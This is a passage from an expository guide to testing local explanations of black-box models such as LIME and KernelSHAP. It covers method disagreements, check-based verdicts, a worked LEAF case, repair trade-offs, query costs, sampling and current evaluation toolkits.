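The order in which people see the evidence can also affect their conclusions. *DECODE* (2026), a study of experts who labelled the internal features of AI models, describes one who looked at the consensus of several automatic explainers before looking at the examples and overrode three labels as a result. It recommends examining the evidence first and using the consensus as a check. A tester can do the same by querying f and writing down a conclusion before opening the second explanation.

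### Investigating a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey propose that the tester first confirm that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compare their reference values and how they fill in absent features, and then measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. Under this procedure, the tester calls a disagreement substantive only if it remains after all these checks.

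Giving both methods the same input columns can resolve a disagreement by itself, for example when only one of them has split the applicant's occupation into several columns. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel gave both methods the same 12 columns instead of the 106 yes-or-no columns that the forest used internally. With the 106 columns, occupation alone would have received 15 attributions, and LIME could have generated people with two occupations or none.

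Patel also divided each method's attributions by the sum of their absolute values. This puts both methods on a common scale but doesn't turn slopes into shares. For 3x₁ + x₂, the slopes become 75% and 25%, and the shares become 37.5% and 62.5%. Amparore and colleagues convert Shapley values to slopes, at least for linear models, by dividing each value by the feature's distance from its reference. Here that gives 3/1 = 3 and 5/5 = 1, which are the slopes. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), the same division gives 0.5 and 0.5, while the slopes are 0 and 0. This difference comes from the shape of the function, which rises between the reference and the instance and then flattens out. The conversion fails when a feature is close to its reference value, because it then divides by nearly zero.

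For the second step, the tester should check that the reference values mean the same thing in both tools. Patel used 40 real people as KernelSHAP's background instead of averages, because he had coded each occupation as a whole number and an average of those codes would not have matched any occupation.

In the third step, the tester compares the gap between the methods with each method's run-to-run noise. In the earlier example with 200 samples, LIME ranked the amount above the job in about 24% of runs, so a single LIME run that contradicts KernelSHAP on this ranking doesn't show that the methods disagree. More samples won't correct KernelSHAP's automatic feature selection, so the tester should switch it off, as Patel did.

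Sarpong and Commey go further and state as a principle that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these settings, and otherwise reflects the settings. That seems too strong. Two methods with identical settings would usually differ only through approximation error, so hardly any disagreement could be informative about the model. The slopes and Shapley values of min(1, x₁ + x₂) come from different settings, but a reader who knows what each number means can learn from their difference that the function has an upper limit. The principle is still useful as a warning against treating an unexplained difference as a finding about the model.

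Once the tester understands what each method predicts, the quickest way to settle a remaining conflict is to query f where the predictions differ most:

| Input | Prediction from the slopes | Prediction from the Shapley values | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The slopes correctly predict that lowering both features to 0.6 has no effect, and the Shapley values correctly account for the loss of the whole output when both are lowered to 0. The tester can report these two results, which are more useful than either explanation.

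### Why averaging doesn't settle it

Averaging different methods mixes answers to different questions, whereas averaging several runs of one method reduces its noise. For 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 5), averaging the slopes (3 and 1) with the shares (3 and 5) gives 3 for each feature, which suggests that the features are equally important. Neither method found that. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), the average is 0.25 for each feature, which is neither the effect of a small change nor a share of the output.

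Taking a vote among methods has the same weakness as relying on their agreement. If three methods each identify the right main feature 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right at least 78% of the time. If their errors are identical, the vote is right 70% of the time, no better than one method. Extra methods that use the same artificial inputs could outvote the one method that avoids them.

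Choosing the explanation that looks most sensible is worse, because an odd-looking one may accurately describe a bad model, as it did for the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers. One participant in Krishna and colleagues' study noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, and suggested this might be a sign of biased data. Changing those two features and querying f again would show whether the network relies on them.

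## Reaching a verdict from the results

A tester who has run all the checks has a page of numbers, and some of them may conflict. The loan officer needs to know whether the explanation can go into the letter to the applicant. To decide, the tester can put each result beside the pass mark set in advance and write down what follows from it. This is the record for the 22-year-old, for whom the officer wants to name two reasons for the refusal:

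| Check | Measure | Pass mark | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Weighted share of impossible applicants | At most 5% | 0% | Continue |
| Locality | Order and size of the coefficients at every kernel width | Same order, no change above 0.05 | Same order, largest change 0.05 | Continue, but claim nothing about ages between 22 and 40 |
| Local fit, two features | R² and gap at the instance | At least 0.8 and at most 0.05 | 0.85 and 0.042 | Two features are enough |
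| Response of f | Fall in the score when the named pair changes | Larger than for any other pair | 0.60, against 0.50 and 0.45 | Name the job and the amount |
| Run-to-run noise | Runs with the same top two | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20, since every run uses all eight applicants | Continue |
| Small input changes | Same top two for a similar applicant | None set | Not run | Claim nothing about other applicants |
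| Second method | Same top two from KernelSHAP | Yes | Yes | Adds little, because it used the same eight scores |
| Advice | Score after the applicant finds a job as a clerk | Below 0.5 | 0.55 | Do not advise it |

The officer can name the two reasons. The last row fails, but the letter doesn't depend on it. The tester left out one check because the letter concerns a single applicant, and the record shows what the officer can't claim as a result.

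### Which results depend on which

The order of the rows matters because a failure near the top can make later results uninformative. A surrogate with an R² of 0.9 on impossible applicants, or on people very unlike the applicant whose decision is being explained, may describe f poorly near that applicant. The tester should therefore check realism and locality before interpreting the local fit.

The tester has to consider noise before the results for small input changes and the second method, because they can't interpret either without knowing how much two runs for the same applicant differ.

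Changing the application directly is an exception, because it doesn't use the surrogate. A tester can do this first, and it may be the only test needed if the officer just wants to give advice.

Passing a test is no evidence that an explanation can be trusted if the explanation method guarantees a pass. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, explained a neural network that detects faults in power lines from six current and voltage readings. They measured the fidelity of SHAP by checking whether the attributions and the baseline add up to the network's output. The score was 1.00, and they concluded that the explanations were accurate and reliable enough for safety-critical monitoring.

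But Shapley values always add up to the model's output, so the score isn't evidence of accuracy. A random forest scored 0.985, which Nanduri and colleagues explain by saying that forests are harder to approximate. Shapley values for a forest should add up too, so I suspect a mismatch in the calculation, such as comparing the attributions with a different output. The framework also passes its fidelity scores to a language model that writes explanations for non-specialists, who are unlikely to know that the method guarantees this score.

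For each row, the tester should work out what a useless explanation would score. If that score would pass, the row needs a different measure or a baseline.

### Four verdicts

The tester can then choose one of four verdicts:

- **Rely on it for the stated use.** Every check that this use requires has passed, with settings fixed in advance.
- **Use it only as a shortlist.** The explanation names the right features reliably, but the sizes, predictions or advice that somebody wanted from it failed.
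- **Repair and retest.** A required check failed, or nobody ran it, and the tester can still do something about it.
- **Do not use it.** The repairs failed, the budget ran out, or querying f directly would answer the question better.

An average of the scores can't replace these rules. A method that returns the same list for every applicant is perfectly stable, and in an average its stability would make up for its lack of faithfulness. (The "Trust Score" in the malnutrition audit has this weakness.)

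### A case scored with LEAF

Amparore and colleagues built LEAF, a Python framework that scores LIME and SHAP explanations, and demonstrated it on a forest of 50 decision trees. The forest uses ten features, mainly personality traits, to predict whether someone frequently consumes caffeine. It gave one person a score of 0.72 for "frequent". The team used each method to find the four most important features, running it 50 times with 5,000 samples per run.

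| LEAF's score | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Local fit | 0.762 | 0.375 |
| Match with f(x) | 0.78 | 0.949 |
| Same features in repeated runs | Below 1 | 1 |
| Prescriptivity | Lower | Higher |

Local fit here is an F1 score, which compares classes instead of scores. Precision is the share of samples labelled "frequent" by g that f also labels "frequent", and recall is the share of f's "frequent" samples that g finds. F1 combines them:

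F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A surrogate that labelled everybody "frequent" would have a recall of 1. If f gave that label to 62% of the samples, the surrogate's precision would be 0.62 and its F1 would be 0.77. LIME's F1 of 0.762 could therefore be no better than that of a surrogate that ignores the features, and a reader can't tell without knowing the share of samples that f labels "frequent". The samples are also widely scattered, because LEAF adds noise as large as each feature's spread in the training data.

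SHAP's low score of 0.375 may come from LEAF's conversion of Shapley values to slopes, which fails for features close to their reference values. A feature that is 0.01 from its reference and has an attribution of 0.02 gets a slope of 2, although f can only vary between 0 and 1. The low score doesn't mean the Shapley values themselves are wrong.

The match with f(x) is 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|, or zero if that is negative, where g uses only the four listed features. LIME's average match of 0.78 implies an average gap of 0.22, which is the distance from f(x) = 0.72 to the cutoff of 0.5, so some of LIME's surrogates may have put this person in the wrong class. SHAP's baseline and four features add up to 0.67, which is on the correct side of the cutoff. The six omitted contributions sum to only 0.05, but they could be individually large and cancel one another.

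LEAF compares repeated runs by dividing the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either. Two lists of four with three features in common score 3/5 = 0.6, and random lists of four from ten features average 0.27. The measure ignores the features' order and the sign and size of their weights. SHAP got a perfect score with ten features, but that was guaranteed because it could evaluate all 1,024 subsets. On datasets with 15, 30 and 279 features, SHAP's lists varied too, and Amparore and colleagues concluded that it isn't generally more stable than LIME.

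Prescriptivity measures how well the explanation works as a recipe for changing the class. LEAF finds the nearest input x′ at which g returns 0.5, then queries f there. The score is

1 − 2 · |f(x′) − 0.5|

or zero if that is negative. In a separate example about heart disease, changing three of a patient's features, including a blood pressure of 235 that became 125.5, lowered the risk score from 0.81 to about 0.49. That gives a prescriptivity of 0.98.

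Prescriptivity is high when f(x′) is near the cutoff on either side, so a high score doesn't mean that the recipe works. If f(x′) is 0.55, prescriptivity is 0.90 although the class hasn't changed, whereas at 0.05 the class has changed decisively but prescriptivity is only 0.10.

The published formula for x′ also needs care. It changes each feature by (0.5 − g(x)) / wᵢ, where wᵢ is that feature's slope. Changing one feature by this amount is enough to bring g to 0.5, so changing all four overshoots. Starting from SHAP's 0.67, g would fall by 4 × 0.17 to −0.01. To reach the nearest point where g = 0.5, each feature should instead change by (0.5 − g(x)) · wᵢ / Σ wⱼ². A tester who uses LEAF should check which formula the code uses.

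### Two uses, two verdicts

For a researcher who wants to name the four features that contributed most to this person's score, SHAP's list is the better candidate because it repeats exactly and nearly reaches 0.72. But LEAF doesn't test whether the samples are realistic, how wide the neighbourhood should be, whether f responds more to these four features than to others, or whether a small change in the input would change the list. It also shows LIME and SHAP side by side without measuring their agreement.

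The verdict on SHAP is therefore "repair and retest", though little work remains. If all four features raised the score, the researcher can replace them together and compare the fall in score with the fall from replacing each of the other 209 sets of four. SHAP has already queried f on every subset, so this test needs no new queries if the researcher saved the outputs. If replacing the named four produces the largest fall and the samples are realistic, the list can serve as a shortlist. LIME gets the same verdict but needs more work, because its list changes between runs and its surrogate differs from f(x) by 0.22.

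Suppose the researcher wants to know what the forest would predict if the person's personality scores were slightly different. One query to the forest gives the answer. Neither explanation should be used for this, because SHAP's surrogate fits badly and LIME's may fit no better than a constant. Even if the prediction changed, that wouldn't mean the person drank less coffee. Amparore and colleagues make the same point about the heart patient, who doesn't become healthier because the model's output changes.

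### Repairs and their side effects

Fixing one failure can cause another, so the tester needs to know which results to look at again:

| Failure | First repair to try | What may get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible samples | Choose compatible reference values, or sample from similar real records | Correlated features become harder to separate |
| Neighbourhood too wide | Draw samples from a narrower range around the instance | The explanation covers smaller changes |
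| Poor local fit | Shrink the region, then try a surrogate that can bend | The explanation gets longer or noisier |
| Large gap at the instance | Force g to match f(x) | Local fit elsewhere |
| f doesn't respond to the named features | Replace related features together, then try other reference values | Realism |
| Runs disagree | Use more samples, or report a tie | Cost |
| A small input change alters the explanation | Query f around both inputs, and average only if the method is at fault | Detail at the instance itself |
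| No short list passes | Group related columns and show the remainder | Detail within each group |
| Two methods disagree | Match their outputs, columns and reference values | The methods become less independent |

After a repair, the tester should repeat that check and every later one that used the old samples or settings.

Compactness and local fit conflict most directly. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) write the trade-off as minimising error + λ · complexity, where λ sets the penalty for each extra piece of explanation. For the loan applicant, we can use 1 − R² as the error and K as the complexity. The best list has three features if λ is 0.1, two if it is 0.2 and one if it is 0.4. The data don't determine λ, so it is easier to defend setting a minimum fit and then taking the shortest explanation that reaches it.

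Longer lists also look more stable because they overlap more by chance. With ten features, two random lists of four average 0.27 on LEAF's repetition score, and two random lists of eight average 0.67. A tester who raises K to make the runs agree should compare the new score with the score expected by chance at that K.

A developer can also make explanations look better by choosing a different black box. On the drug data, explanations of a linear model and a logistic regression had high local fit, but the models' accuracies were only 58.3% and 58.8%. Explanations of the two most accurate models, at 90.4% and 92.5%, had very poor local fit with both LIME and SHAP. Good explanation scores are of little use to an applicant if the model is wrong much more often.

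### What testing costs

For one applicant, the tester needs 100,000 queries to run LIME 20 times with 5,000 samples per run, and another 500,000 to explain 20 nearby inputs five times each. At the speeds Ribeiro and colleagues reported, these 120 runs would take about six minutes for their random forest and 20 hours for their image network.

KernelSHAP can require more queries than its number of samples suggests, because it queries f once per background row for each subset. A run with 1,500 subsets and 40 background rows needs 60,000 queries.

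Several checks need few or no extra queries. The tester can count impossible samples before querying f, then reuse the saved outputs for the width sweep, the local fit and the choice of K. Testing the officer's claims about three features takes at most eight queries. Running these checks first avoids making half a million queries on an explanation that has already failed. Yao and colleagues recommend reporting the running time, hardware limits and query budget with the results, because a small budget may explain a weak result.

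### Every explanation or a sample

A lender that refuses 10,000 people a year would need six billion queries to run the full programme on every refusal. It can instead run the programme on a random sample of cases and report the share that passes. Yao and colleagues suggest something similar for local fit, which they call "coverage" (a different measure from the coverage of a rule).

If all 100 cases in a random sample pass, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of its explanations would fail. But among 10,000 people, almost 300 could still have explanations that would fail, and the lender can't tell from the sample who they are.

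A random sample can also miss the cases where an explanation is most likely to fail. Frost days made up 1% of the Polish weather data, so a sample of 100 would contain one on average. The lender should sample separately from unusual applicants, from applicants near the cutoff and from any group whose treatment is in question.

The reasonable compromise is to run the quick checks on every explanation and the slow ones on the sample. If the sample shows that a large gap at the instance, for example, often goes with failure on a slow check, the lender can use the gap to decide which other explanations need all the checks. If an applicant appeals, the lender should run all the checks on that applicant's explanation regardless of the gap, because an average pass rate doesn't establish whether an individual explanation can be trusted.

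### Repairing without fishing for a pass

"Repair and retest" gives a bad explanation another chance to pass. If it has a one in five chance on each attempt, as in the earlier example, and the attempts are independent, two repairs raise its overall chance of passing to 49%. To keep the overall chance at 20%, the tester would have to make each of the three attempts strict enough that a bad explanation passed only about 7% of the time.

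Requiring an explanation to pass every check also means rejecting some good ones. If each of six independent checks wrongly rejects a good explanation 5% of the time, 26% of good explanations will fail at least one. Testers will therefore often have an honest reason to suspect that a failure was bad luck, but someone who only wanted the explanation to pass would claim the same thing.

The tester should choose each repair based on how the check failed. For example, a U-shaped pattern of errors points to a bend in f. The tester should also limit the number of repairs in advance, record every attempt, and repeat the checks with new seeds once the settings are final.

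Repeating a check with new random seeds can show that a result was due to chance, but not that it depends on a setting the tester chose, such as the value used to replace pixels. The documentation of Quantus, a toolkit for scoring explanations, gives an example in which this value influences the ranking of explanation methods. If a verdict holds with only one of two equally reasonable replacement values, the tester should report both results and treat the check as failed.

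### Current tools

No single one of the best-known tools covers the whole record. In this table, a dash means that the tool has no listed measure for the check:

| Check | LEAF | Quantus | OpenXAI | Captum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism of the samples | – | – | – | – |
| Locality | – | – | – | – |
| Fit of the surrogate | Yes | Only whether attributions add up | – | Only whether attributions add up |
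| Response of f | Prescriptivity | Yes | Yes | Infidelity |
| Run-to-run noise | Yes | – | – | – |
| Small input changes | – | Yes | Yes | Sensitivity |
| Compactness | User sets K | Yes | – | – |
| Agreement | – | – | With a model whose coefficients are known | – |
| Latest known update | Paper from 2021 | July 2025 | Paper revised March 2024 | April 2026 |

LEAF is the closest match for LIME and KernelSHAP on tabular data, but it may need some changes. The *LEAF* repository on GitHub is a modified copy whose owner removed the training step and adjusted the data shapes to make it run with another model and dataset.

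Quantus has the widest range of measures. Ecosyste.ms' *quantus* lists more than 35 in six categories, including 12 for faithfulness. The "localisation" category tests whether highlighted pixels fall inside a region that somebody marked beforehand, and is unrelated to the width of the neighbourhood. Quantus works with neural networks in PyTorch or TensorFlow. Its randomisation tests change the network's parameters, so an outsider can't run them on a lender's closed model.

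Quantus's developers warn that the inventors of its measures haven't verified the code, which may differ from the original definitions. Version 0.6.0, from 21 July 2025, is the latest according to pepy.tech's *quantus* page, but about 40% of recent downloads were of older versions. Two testers who report the same Quantus measure may therefore have run different code.

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) provides datasets, trained models and public leaderboards for comparing explanation methods. Its *quick start* lists measures of faithfulness, stability and fairness. Some tests use the coefficients of a logistic regression as the right answer, which favours methods that report slopes over those that divide a prediction into shares for each feature. OpenXAI is more useful for choosing a method than for judging one applicant's explanation.

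Captum has the most recent release of the four, version 0.9.0, dated 17 April 2026 in piwheels' *captum*. It explains PyTorch models, and PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* lists infidelity and sensitivity among Captum's algorithms. Captum Insights, an add-on, is no longer supported. A newer package, *xai_evals* (2025), combines LIME, SHAP and other methods with measures of their quality, and works with both classical models and neural networks.

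For a closed lending model, the tester will still have to write short scripts to check realism and locality. The tester should first try all code, whether new or from a package, on a case with a known answer. For f = 3x₁ + x₂, a faithfulness measure should score the correct attributions better than the same attributions swapped. If it doesn't, the fault is in the measure or its settings, and the tester can't trust its scores for the loan applicant.
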